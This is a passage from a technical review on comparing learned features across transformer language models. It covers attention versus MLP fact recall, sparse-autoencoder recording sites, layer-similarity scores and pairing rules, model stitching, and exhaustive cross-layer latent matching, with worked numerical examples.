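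In the main GPT and LLaMA models, restoration and knockout both pointed to early MLPs. In Qwen and the DeepSeek models built on it, restoring early attention had a notably large effect, and knocking it out caused a substantial drop. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-type models recall facts more through early attention than through MLPs. They plot the results of these two tests and report numbers only for severing. The table gives the share of the effect that disappeared when they severed the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated.

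| Model | Layers | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | −0.1% | 83.6% |

These numbers contradict the attention-centred reading, because severing attention has the least effect in the models that supposedly depend on it. Choe and colleagues trust the knockout test more, and argue that information can travel around a single severed attention layer. The three results also fit a division of labour like the one in Llama2-7B, where early attention delivers something the MLPs need to write the fact. Restoring attention would then help and removing it would hurt, but holding the MLPs at their noisy values would block most of the effect.

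The difference between the model families remained when Choe and colleagues tested 100 statements about single-token subjects, which suggests that attention in Qwen is not merely joining the fragments of long names. They also found no consistent link between the difference and MLP width, the number of attention heads, the type of attention or vocabulary size.

The split between families has exceptions. The knockout test pointed to early attention in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and restoration showed a significant contribution from attention as well as MLPs in GPT-2 Large. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results. A researcher should therefore test each network rather than assume from its family which component is responsible.

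### Further evidence on facts and number comparison

In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the restoration test on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts. Attention had its largest effect in the first five layers, and MLPs had theirs in the middle layers. This confirms that early attention matters in Qwen, but it does not show that attention is the main place where Qwen recalls facts.

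The number of layers restored at once can change which component looks important. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes. When the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers together, MLPs had the largest effect. When they intervened on one layer at a time, only the first layer's attention stood out, with an effect of about 0.23, while no single MLP exceeded about 0.03. Many MLPs each contributed a little, and they worked best with the output of that attention module. Restoring the attention module alone gave 0.24 and restoring the MLPs of the next eight layers alone gave 0.78, but restoring all of them together gave 0.94.

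Facts may also have more than one route through a network. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for minimal sets of layers that still let LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B complete a fact. They tested 2,000 prompts per model and replaced the subject's activations in the remaining layers with those of a different subject. The fact was usually available by about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. In about 80 per cent of cases, they found a second set of layers that also worked, typically finishing much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. It is unclear whether the models use these second routes in normal operation. Even so, if a model still answers correctly after a component is removed, that does not prove the component was unused.

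Models also differ in which components they use to compare numbers. In the greater-than task, a model must complete a range of years or prices with a larger number. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked components by how consistently the task's gradients (the sensitivity of the model's error to its weights) involved them across paraphrased prompts. The task was concentrated in two attention heads in GPT-2 Small, while in Pythia-160m it was spread over five heads in the sixth, eighth and ninth layers, plus an MLP component near the end of the network.

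The role of that MLP is less certain than that of the heads. Projecting Pythia's residual stream onto the directions associated with the MLP improved the model's preference for correct answers by 0.55 on years and 0.35 on prices. But it helped about as much with subject–verb agreement, and 22 randomly chosen components scored 0.46 on years. A set of five components specific to the greater-than task scored 1.01, which was significant. Zhang and colleagues warn that their standard evaluation was unstable on this task in Pythia because the model only weakly distinguishes right from wrong answers.

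These studies all measure which components affect an answer. None matched a particular latent in two networks and showed that attention writes it in one and an MLP writes it in the other. Their results make it likely that such cases exist, but provide little evidence of how common they are.

### What each recording site captures

An SAE trained on the residual stream can detect a feature from the layer where it is written until it fades, regardless of which component wrote it. An SAE trained on attention or MLP outputs detects the feature only at layers where that component writes it, but this shows which component wrote it.

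| What the dictionary reads | Where a feature is visible | What it reveals about the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | From the write layer until the feature fades | Nothing directly |
| Attention output | Only where attention writes it | The layer and, with further analysis, the head |
| MLP output | Only where an MLP writes it | The layer |
| MLP input, to predict its output (transcoder) | Only where an MLP writes it | The layer and what the MLP responded to |

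In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on attention in several models of up to 2 billion parameters. They trained one for every layer of GPT-2 Small and judged about 80 per cent of the sampled latents interpretable. In one of their smaller models, they found hundreds of latents for induction, each for a particular next token. They knew of no such latents from MLP SAEs and suspected that these features were unique to attention. If so, a comparison based only on MLP outputs would miss them.

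The SAEs of Kissane and colleagues are trained on the concatenated outputs of all heads, before the matrix $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream. Each latent can be split among the heads, but its decoder vector $d$ must be multiplied by $W_O$ to give the direction $W_O d$ that attention adds to the residual stream. This conversion is not exact in Gemma 2, which applies a further nonlinear step. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) therefore could not use the attention SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, and trained new ones on the final attention output.

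The recording site can affect whether a search finds a match. Suppose an MLP writes the same feature in the invented networks S and D, at layer 2 of 6 in S and layer 5 of 12 in D. A researcher who compares MLP outputs at equal relative depth pairs layer 2 of S with layer 4 of D and finds no match, because D has not written the feature yet. The MLP outputs at layer 3 of S and layer 6 of D don't match either, because both layers come after the one that writes the feature, but the residual streams at those points do match because they still carry it.

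The match appears in 15 of the 72 possible layer pairs when comparing residual streams, but in only one when comparing MLP outputs. If attention writes the feature in D, the match appears in none of the 72 pairs of MLP outputs. Comparing every component of S with every component of D would find it in one of 288 pairs.

### Finding the writer after a match

A better procedure is to match latents in the residual stream first and then look for their writers. The SAE equation from the first section gives a latent's activation after layer $n$ as

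$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( e^\top r_n + b \right)$$

where $e$ is the latent's encoder vector and $b$ collects the constant offsets. Since $r_n$ is a sum, $e^\top r_n$ splits into one contribution for each component, $e^\top a_\ell$ or $e^\top m_\ell$, plus the starting vector's contribution $e^\top r_0$. Some components contribute about the same amount on every token. To discount them, the researcher subtracts each component's average contribution on tokens where the latent is inactive.

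Suppose the latent matches after layer 3 of S and layer 6 of D, and the offset $b$ in D is −2.0. The table gives invented contributions for D.

| Source in D | Latent active | Latent inactive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layers 1 to 4, all components | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Layer 5 attention | 6.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Layer 5 MLP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Layer 6 attention | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
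| Layer 6 MLP | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

The latent's activation is 8.0 − 2.0 = 6.0 in the first case and zero in the second, because 1.6 − 2.0 is negative. Attention in layer 5 accounts for 6.0 of the difference of 6.4, or 94 per cent, so it writes most of the feature. The layer 6 MLP contributes more than the layer 5 MLP when the latent is active, but its contribution is the same when the latent is inactive. If the layer 2 MLP in S accounts for 3.4 of a difference of 4.0 by the same calculation, the networks share the feature but write it with different components.

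The calculation identifies the component that added the feature at this position, but a different component may have computed it. For example, an MLP in layer 3 may have computed the feature at an earlier token, and attention in layer 5 may have copied it to this position. Kissane and colleagues show how to trace the feature back. With the attention weights held fixed, each head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so the attention layer's contribution can be split by head and source token. The researcher can then repeat the calculation at the source token. An MLP is harder to trace through because its output does not divide into separate contributions from its inputs.

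Laptev and colleagues use a quicker method that needs no text. They take the decoder vector of a latent in the residual stream after a layer and find its highest cosine similarity with the latents at each of three earlier points: the preceding residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. This works because all four SAEs belong to the same network. High similarity only with the preceding stream suggests that the feature was already there, and high similarity only with a component suggests that the component created it. If both are high, the component probably modified an existing feature. If neither is high, the method doesn't identify the feature's origin, which was common in the first few layers of Gemma 2 2B.

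Normalisation can make the contributions misleading. They add up exactly if the SAE reads the raw residual stream. If it reads a normalised stream, every contribution is divided by a scale that depends on the whole vector. Researchers usually fix this scale at its recorded value, but removing a component changes it. In the example, removing the 6.1 from layer 5 attention leaves 1.9, which is below the 2.0 needed to activate the latent. If the removal also shrinks the scale by 10 per cent, the remaining 1.9 becomes 1.9 / 0.9 = 2.1, and the latent stays weakly active.

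Feature drift, the change in a feature's direction from layer to layer, causes a different error. Suppose the researcher uses an SAE after layer 9 of D, and the latent's encoder vector is 60 degrees from the direction in which layer 5 wrote the feature. The projection of layer 5's output onto that vector is half as large as it would be onto the original direction, since cos 60° = 0.5. The researcher would then attribute much of the feature to the components in layers 6 to 9 that turned it. Using the earliest layer at which the latent is clearly readable is therefore safer.

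Even then, an encoder vector may respond to other features that tend to occur alongside the intended one. Researchers should confirm the result by replacing the output of the component suspected of writing the feature with its average, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the latent stops activating. If it still activates, a backup component may have taken over.

### Networks with several residual streams

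Some recent transformers replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, a design called hyper-connections. With $n$ streams, the state at each token is a matrix $X_\ell$ with one row per stream. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, give the update as

$$X_{\ell} = H^{\mathrm{res}}_\ell X_{\ell-1} + \left(H^{\mathrm{post}}_\ell\right)^\top F_\ell\left(H^{\mathrm{pre}}_\ell X_{\ell-1}\right)$$

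with the layers renumbered here to fit the earlier equations. $H^{\mathrm{pre}}_\ell$ mixes the streams into one input for the computation $F_\ell$, $H^{\mathrm{post}}_\ell$ distributes the result among the streams, and $H^{\mathrm{res}}_\ell$ exchanges information between them. All three depend on the token.

The stream numbers are arbitrary, because renumbering the streams and rearranging the three matrices to match leaves the network's computation unchanged. A feature in stream 2 of one network may therefore be in stream 0 of another, so a comparison must match streams as well as layers and components. If S and D each had four streams, a full search of single streams would cover 24 × 48 = 1,152 pairs instead of 72.

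Most features may gather in one stream. Alimaskina and colleagues studied a 12-layer model with four streams and found that its layers mostly read from and wrote to a single stream. At every second layer, they also trained a separate crosscoder on all four streams and assigned each latent to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. Stream 3 held most latents in the earliest layers, and stream 2 held most from layer 4 onward. Because the crosscoders were trained separately, these results show that features concentrate in different streams at different depths, but not that any particular feature moved from one stream to the other.

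The imbalance was weaker in models with more streams but still present with 16. It also shrank when Alimaskina and colleagues gave the streams slightly different starting values. A researcher therefore cannot assume that another network has one dominant stream. Training the SAE on $H^{\mathrm{pre}}_\ell X_{\ell-1}$, the combined vector that a layer reads, avoids choosing a stream but would miss features that the layer ignores. An SAE trained on all the streams side by side would include those features but need a larger input.

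Finding which component writes a feature also takes an extra step, because a component's contribution to a stream depends on its write weight for that stream, set by $H^{\mathrm{post}}$, and on any later mixing by $H^{\mathrm{res}}$. In the models that Alimaskina and colleagues examined, mixing was weak after the earliest layers, so multiplying the component's projection by its write weight should give a reasonable estimate in those later layers.

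## Pairing the layers of two networks

After deciding what to record, a researcher must choose which layer of one network to compare with which layer of the other. The estimated shift often leaves a wide range of candidates. The researcher can narrow the range by scoring how similar every layer of one network is to every layer of the other. This takes little compute because it requires no SAE, but each score compares whole layers and may not hold for a particular feature.

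### Scoring every pair of layers

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Run the same texts through both networks and record the residual stream after every layer. Many researchers keep only the last token of each text, which gives one vector per text and allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers.
2. Compute a similarity score for each layer of network A with each layer of network B.
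3. Arrange the scores in a matrix with one row per layer of A and one column per layer of B.
4. Look for the cells with high scores and choose pairs of layers from them.

The score has to work for networks that differ in basis and width. One that does is mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity. For each text $x$ in a collection $D$, the researcher finds the $k$ other texts whose activations are closest to those of $x$ at layer $i$ of A, and calls this set $N^A_i(x)$. The set $N^B_j(x)$ is the same for layer $j$ of B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

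$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{k\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left| N^A_i(x) \cap N^B_j(x) \right|$$

Rotating all the activations of a network does not change which texts are close to each other, so the score stays the same.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) gives an example with 2,048 web texts and $k = 10$. For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, so this text contributes 0.7 to the average. Many of the neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, though they had little to do with climbing. Layer 30 of the Llama model shared no neighbours with layer 10, but it shared six with layer 40 of the Gemma model. If the neighbours were random, the expected score would be 10/2,047, or about 0.005.

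Two older scores are also common. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) keeps the directions in which each layer's activations vary most and measures how strongly the best-matching combinations of those directions correlate. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how similar each pair of texts is within each layer, then how closely those similarities match across the two layers. A researcher can also fill the matrix with the errors of linear maps fitted between layers, as Csordás and colleagues did for two Qwen models.

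### The diagonal pattern in 24 models

Wolfram and Schein computed these matrices for every pair among 24 open-weight models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. In each matrix, the high scores ran along a diagonal from the first layers of both models to the last. The most similar pairs of layers in the middle of the networks were about as similar as those near the beginning and end. They also found the pattern with other values of $k$, even when comparing only the nearest neighbour.

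To test the pattern statistically, they compared the average score near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the shallower one $m$, they count layer $i$ of the deeper model and layer $j$ of the shallower one as near the diagonal when

$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so the cells violate the independence that an ordinary significance test assumes. Wolfram and Schein therefore used a block bootstrap, building 100,000 scrambled versions of each matrix from randomly chosen 5 × 5 blocks. This preserves the similarity between neighbouring cells but destroys any larger pattern. They counted how often a scrambled matrix had as large a difference as the real one. The largest p-value for any pair of models was about 0.005, or 0.015 with 10 × 10 blocks.

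This is strong evidence that similarity depends on depth, but it doesn't show which layers correspond when the models differ greatly in depth. For models with 80 and 32 layers, the region near the diagonal covers 49 of the 80 possible partners for each layer of the shallower model, or 61 per cent of the matrix. It includes pairs with equal layer numbers, pairs at equal relative depth and pairs equally far from the output, so the test cannot distinguish between these three ways of pairing layers.

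In the matrix for Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers correspond almost one to one, many middle layers of the Llama model correspond to a few in Mistral, and the late layers all resemble one another. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs similar early layers to parse its input, while smaller models can compress the more abstract work in the middle. They also write that the most similar layers stay close to equal relative depth in every pair of models, which is hard to reconcile with the pattern for this pair. If layer 10 of Mistral corresponds to about layer 10 of the Llama model, equal relative depth is off by about 15 layers, because it pairs layer 10 with layer 25.

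The pattern also depends on the text. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers all resembled one another, apparently because they grouped strings by their last few characters, while middle layers differed between models. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version matched closely at every depth on web text, but their late layers were much less similar on prompts that contained instructions. When one model read English book passages and the other read German translations, only a weak diagonal remained. A researcher looking for a particular feature should therefore include plenty of text on which it is active. If the matrix uses only the last token of each text, the feature should be active on that token.

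### Rules for choosing pairs

The simplest rule, which doesn't need the matrix, is to pair layers at equal relative depth, rounded to a whole layer. A variant counts back from the output, pairing the last layers, then the second-to-last layers, and so on.

Another rule uses the matrix to pair each layer with its highest-scoring partner, but it treats each layer separately. Several layers can get the same partner while other layers remain unused, and the pairs can change depending on which network the researcher starts from. Small differences in score can also give neighbouring layers partners that are far apart, especially where many scores are similar, as in the late layers of the Llama and Mistral models.

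An order-preserving rule avoids this by requiring later layers of A to have later partners in B. *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (2021) finds the best such pairing with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by extending the solutions of smaller ones. Let $V(i,j)$ be the highest total score for pairing the first $i$ layers of the shallower network with partners among the first $j$ layers of the deeper one. Layer $j$ either becomes the partner of layer $i$ or stays unused:

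$$V(i,j) = \max\big\{\, V(i-1,j-1) + s_{ij},\;\; V(i,j-1) \,\big\}$$

The paper minimises a cost instead of maximising a score, and it also fixes the first and last layers as pairs.

In the following invented example, network A has 3 layers and network B has 5.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
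| A3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The rules give different partners for the layers of A:

| Rule | A1 | A2 | A3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal relative depth | B2 | B3 | B5 | 1.60 |
| Best-scoring layer | B1 | B5 | B4 | 2.25 |
| Order-preserving | B1 | B2 | B4 | 2.20 |
| Order-preserving, first and last layers fixed | B1 | B2 | B5 | 2.10 |

The best-scoring rule pairs A2 with a later layer than the one it pairs with A3, because of a score difference of 0.05. The order-preserving rule keeps the layers in sequence, with a score 0.05 lower.

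Several methods relax the requirement that each layer has only one partner. Dynamic time warping, which comes from speech recognition, also preserves order but lets a layer pair with several consecutive layers. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, use it to compare 43 models of different depth. *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* (2025) uses CKA to divide the deeper model into segments of consecutive, similar layers. For graph neural networks, *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds an order-preserving path through a CKA matrix and subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference in relative depth, though a clear difference in similarity can outweigh the penalty.

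Optimal transport does not require the layers to stay in order. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, assign every layer of a network the same weight and look for the cheapest way to distribute the weight of A's layers over B's:

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, C_{ij} \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{L_A}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{L_B}$$

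$C_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity between layer $i$ of one network and layer $j$ of the other, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight that connects them. Networks of equal depth get a one-to-one pairing. If the depths differ, one layer of the shallower network connects to several layers of the deeper one.

In comparisons of Llama and Qwen models, Shah and Khosla found that the connections mostly ran along the diagonal, and they emphasise that their method does not impose this order. However, it does impose the spacing, because it gives all layers in a network equal weight. With 32 and 80 layers, each layer of the shallower network must cover 2.5 layers of the deeper one. If the connections keep the layers in order, the shallower network's layer 1 must cover the deeper network's layers 1, 2 and half of layer 3, its layer 2 must cover the next two and a half, and so on, so layers are matched at equal relative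 depth. Optimal transport with equal weights therefore cannot reveal a pattern like the one in the Llama and Mistral models, where early layers match one to one and middle layers are compressed.

### How the rules perform

Shah and Khosla tested their method on six pairs of language models by reconstructing one model's activations from the other's. The correlation between real and reconstructed activations was 0.38 to 0.56, compared with 0.35 to 0.52 when each layer used only its best partner. But a control suggests that little of this advantage comes from pairing the right layers, and that combining several layers helps even when they are the wrong ones. When they shuffled the connections, so that each layer received a mixture meant for another layer, the correlation fell by only 0.01 to 0.05. In four of the six pairs, the shuffled mixtures still did better than the single best layers.

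The method also matches individual coordinates of the activations, which have different meanings in different networks. Shah and Khosla developed a version that fits a rotation first. It worked much better on vision models but required too much computation to run on language models.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, compare the rules more directly. They took seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from three families and trained maps that predict the activations of one model from those of another, in both directions, for 42 ordered pairs. Their own method predicts each target layer $j$ from a weighted mixture of all source layers,

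$$\tilde r_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, r_i$$

and then converts the mixture to the target model's basis. A small network learns the weights $\alpha_{ji}$ and can change them for each prompt. For comparison, they replaced the learned weights with fixed pairings and trained the rest in the same way. The table shows how often a predicted activation was closer to the target model's real activation for the same prompt than to those for other prompts.

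| Pairing | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Counting back from the output | 0.716 | 0.759 | not applicable |
| Mixture weighted by CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Learned mixture | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

Pairing layers at equal relative depth worked well for a rule that uses no data. It clearly beat the CKA mixture, probably because CKA scores differ so little between neighbouring layers that the mixture blends too many of them. The learned mixture did better still, and its gains were largest between models from different families. Most of its weight was near equal relative depth, but each target layer used a band of source layers. When Sudakov and colleagues restricted the mixture to one source layer, performance dropped substantially.

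The learned weights are weaker evidence about which layers correspond, because a large weight does not necessarily mean that two layers hold the same features. The weights change with the prompt. All layers also share the same conversion to the target's basis, so mixing layers may partly compensate for a conversion that works poorly for some layers.

The learned mixture's advantage over equal relative depth was also smaller in a practical test. Sudakov and colleagues trained probes on the target model to detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions, then applied them to activations predicted from the source model. They measured performance with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. From smaller to larger models, the probes scored 0.693 with the learned mixture and 0.664 with equal relative depth. From larger to smaller models, they scored 0.658 and 0.654, a difference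 within the variation between training runs.

### Stitching two layers together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, which a high similarity score doesn't show. The researcher trains a simple map, called a stitch, from a layer of one network to a layer of the other. The researcher then runs the first network up to the chosen layer, converts its activations with the stitch, and runs the second network's remaining layers on the result. If the combined model still predicts text well, the two layers hold much of the same information in forms that a simple map can relate.

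Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained stitches between smaller and larger models of the same family. Each pair of layers has one map up to the larger model and one map down to the smaller:

$$T_\uparrow(r_A) = P_\uparrow r_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(r_B) = P_\downarrow r_B + b_\downarrow$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the residual streams of the smaller and larger model on the same token. Training minimises four mean squared errors:

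$$\begin{aligned} \mathcal{L} = \; & \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(r_A),\, r_B\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(r_B),\, r_A\big) \\ & + \alpha\, \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(r_A)),\, r_A\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(r_B)),\, r_B\big) \end{aligned}$$

The first two terms make each map predict the other model's activations. The last two make the maps undo each other, so that mapping an activation to the other model and back roughly recovers its original value. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

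They picked a layer in the smaller model more or less arbitrarily and paired it with the layer of the larger model that had the highest SVCCA score. The table compares these pairs with pairs of layers at equal relative depth.

| Models | Layer in the smaller model | Best layer in the larger model | Layer at equal relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 3 of 6 | 4 of 12 | 6 |
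| GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium | 6 of 12 | 10 of 24 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 26 | 33 of 42 | 32 |

In the Gemma pair, the best layer is at almost exactly the same relative depth. In the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, it lies between the layer with the same number and the layer at the same relative depth. The best layer also depends on the score used. In Pythia-160m, it is later under the SAE-based measure of Lan and colleagues than under SVCCA.

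Chen and colleagues then measured how well the stitched models predict the next token. Lower losses are better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

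The stitched models work, but only the one that starts in GPT-2 Small and finishes in GPT-2 Medium does about as well as the smaller model alone. The others do worse than both of the models they combine. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as support for weak universality. They trained a stitch for only one pair of layers in each pair of models, so the losses do not show whether the layers selected using SVCCA were the best ones.

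### Transferring latents, probes and steering vectors

A stitch can also transfer a single feature between networks. To use a latent from the smaller model, with encoder vector $e$ and decoder vector $d$, in the larger model, the researcher maps the larger model's activation down, applies the latent, and maps the result back up. Because both maps are affine, this is equivalent to a latent in the larger model with encoder vector $P_\downarrow^\top e$, decoder vector $P_\uparrow d$, and adjusted constant offsets. The researcher can calculate where the feature should be in the larger model and check whether the transferred latent responds to the same text.

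Whole SAEs transferred imperfectly. The share of variance that the SAE did not reconstruct rose from 17 to 52 per cent between the Pythia models, from 11 to 39 per cent between the GPT-2 models and from 21 to 42 per cent between the Gemma models. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because latents from a narrower model cannot cover every dimension of a wider one. The transferred SAEs were still a good starting point for further training, which in Pythia-160m reached about 90 per cent of explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch.

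Chen and colleagues also examined which latents transferred well between the GPT-2 models. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They classed latents that stayed active across the rewrites, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. To score a transfer, they multiplied each latent's activation by its direct effect on the token that came next and correlated the results across the two models. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or badly.

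On average across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the full residual stream of Pythia-70m was about as accurate on stitched activations from Pythia-160m as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. Probes built from a few SAE latents transferred less well on datasets about programming languages and natural languages, but retraining them on the same latents fixed this.

Steering vectors gave the most uneven results. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make a Gemma model answer in another language and transferred them between the two sizes. A German vector from the 2B model made the 9B model answer in German 83 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a vector computed in the 9B model. For Greek, the figures were 4 and 87 per cent. For French, they were 69 and 9 per cent, so the 9B model's own vectors were not always a reliable comparison. Vectors for languages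 that are common in web text generally transferred better.

The failures could arise because the stitch learned little about languages that are rare in its training text, or because the larger model represents some languages best at another layer. Testing a single pair of layers cannot distinguish these explanations, and a researcher who tested only Greek could wrongly conclude that the two models do not share language features.

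### When the best pair is wrong for a feature

All these rules select the pair of layers that fits best overall, which can be the wrong pair for a minority of features. Suppose 90 per cent of the features in a layer of network A match layer 6 of network B with a score of 0.8 and layer 9 with a score of 0.6. The other 10 per cent match layer 6 with a score of 0.1 and layer 9 with a score of 0.8. The average score is 0.73 at layer 6 and 0.62 at layer 9, so every rule based on the average selects layer 6, where a tenth of the features seem to be missing.

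Most whole-layer scores also give some features more weight than others. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, show that CKA depends heavily on the directions with the most variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, and two layers are identical except that one lacks direction $j$, their CKA score is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\lambda_j^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

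If a layer has two directions with variances of 100 and 10, removing the weaker one deletes 9 per cent of the variance but lowers the score only from 1 to 0.995. A rarely active feature usually adds little variance, so it could be absent from a layer without noticeably changing the layer's score.

The effect is large in practice. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) removed directions from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those with the least variance. CKA showed no detectable difference until 97 per cent of the directions were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Mutual nearest neighbours can have a similar problem, because a few strong features may determine which texts are close together, as the mentions of Twitter may have done in Wolfram and Schein's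 example.

Layers at the same relative depth can also emphasise different features. Jalouzot and colleagues measured how much each of 12 linguistic features influences the distances between sentences in a layer's activations. At layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B, the most important feature was the type of relative clause, which distinguishes "the man who saw the dog" from "the man whom the dog saw". This feature mattered little at layer 16 of Qwen3-4B, although both layers are close to the middle of their networks. The Qwen layer was the most dissimilar match they found for that Pythia layer, so typical pairs would differ less. They also found that the 12 features together explained the distances best at a similar relative depth in models of the same family, but that this depth differed between families. Matching layers by relative depth may therefore be safer for two Pythia models than for a Pythia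 and a Qwen model.

The choice of layers can greatly affect how well probes for specific concepts transfer between models. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred probes for five safety-related concepts from four layers of Qwen-7B to four layers each of Qwen-2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. It reports average scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between the two Qwen models, probes from every source layer transferred best to the layer halfway through the larger model, but for source layers in the second half of the smaller model, the layer at equal relative depth was almost as good. At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, a quarter of the way through, probes from the layer at equal relative depth in Qwen-7B scored only 0.63, while probes from Qwen-7B's last layer scored 0.91. A researcher who compared Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B only at a quarter of their depth would probably have concluded that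 they represent these concepts differently.

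## Searching every layer for a feature's counterpart

An all-layer search compares each latent in one network with every latent in every layer of the other to find its best match and the layer that match is in. This avoids using one pair of layers for all features, since a pair that suits most of them can be wrong for the rest. The search needs an SAE for every layer of both networks and a very large number of correlations, which may be why full searches are rare.

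### The procedure

The search extends fixed-layer matching and has four steps.

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both networks, or download existing ones.
2. On the same text, correlate each latent in network A with every latent in every layer of network B.
3. For each latent in A, keep the highest correlation, along with the partner and the layer that produced it.
4. Repeat the search from B to A and check which matches are mutual.

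Write $(\ell, i)$ for latent $i$ in layer $\ell$ of A, and $(m, j)$ for latent $j$ in layer $m$ of B. The score of a latent in A is its maximum pairwise correlation,

$$\rho(\ell, i) = \max_{m,\, j} \; C_{(\ell, i),\,(m, j)}$$

where $C$ is the activation correlation from the first section. The value of $m$ at the maximum is the matched layer. Fixed-layer matching uses the same formula but holds $m$ constant.

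The result depends on the direction of the search, because the best partner in B for a latent in A may correlate better with a different latent in A. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares SAEs by their decoder vectors, lists three matching rules that can also be applied to correlations. One-way matching accepts every latent's best partner. Mutual matching accepts a pair only if each latent is the other's best partner. Greedy matching takes the highest-scoring pair, removes both latents, and repeats until no pair above the threshold remains. The paper favors mutual matching as the most conservative rule. Greedy matching finds every mutual pair, because no other pair involving either latent scores higher, but it also pairs latents that are each other's second- or third-best partners.

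### Cost

Wang and colleagues searched for matching features between a 12-layer and a 24-layer network, with 24,576 latents per layer. The smaller network has 294,912 latents and the larger has 589,824, which gives about 1.7 × 10¹¹ pairs. Storing one four-byte number for each pair would take about 700 gigabytes.

A researcher never needs all these numbers at once, because running sums are enough to calculate a correlation. For a latent with activations $f$ and another with activations $g$ over $T$ tokens,

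$$C = \frac{T \sum fg - \sum f \sum g}{\sqrt{\big(T \sum f^2 - (\sum f)^2\big)\big(T \sum g^2 - (\sum g)^2\big)}}$$

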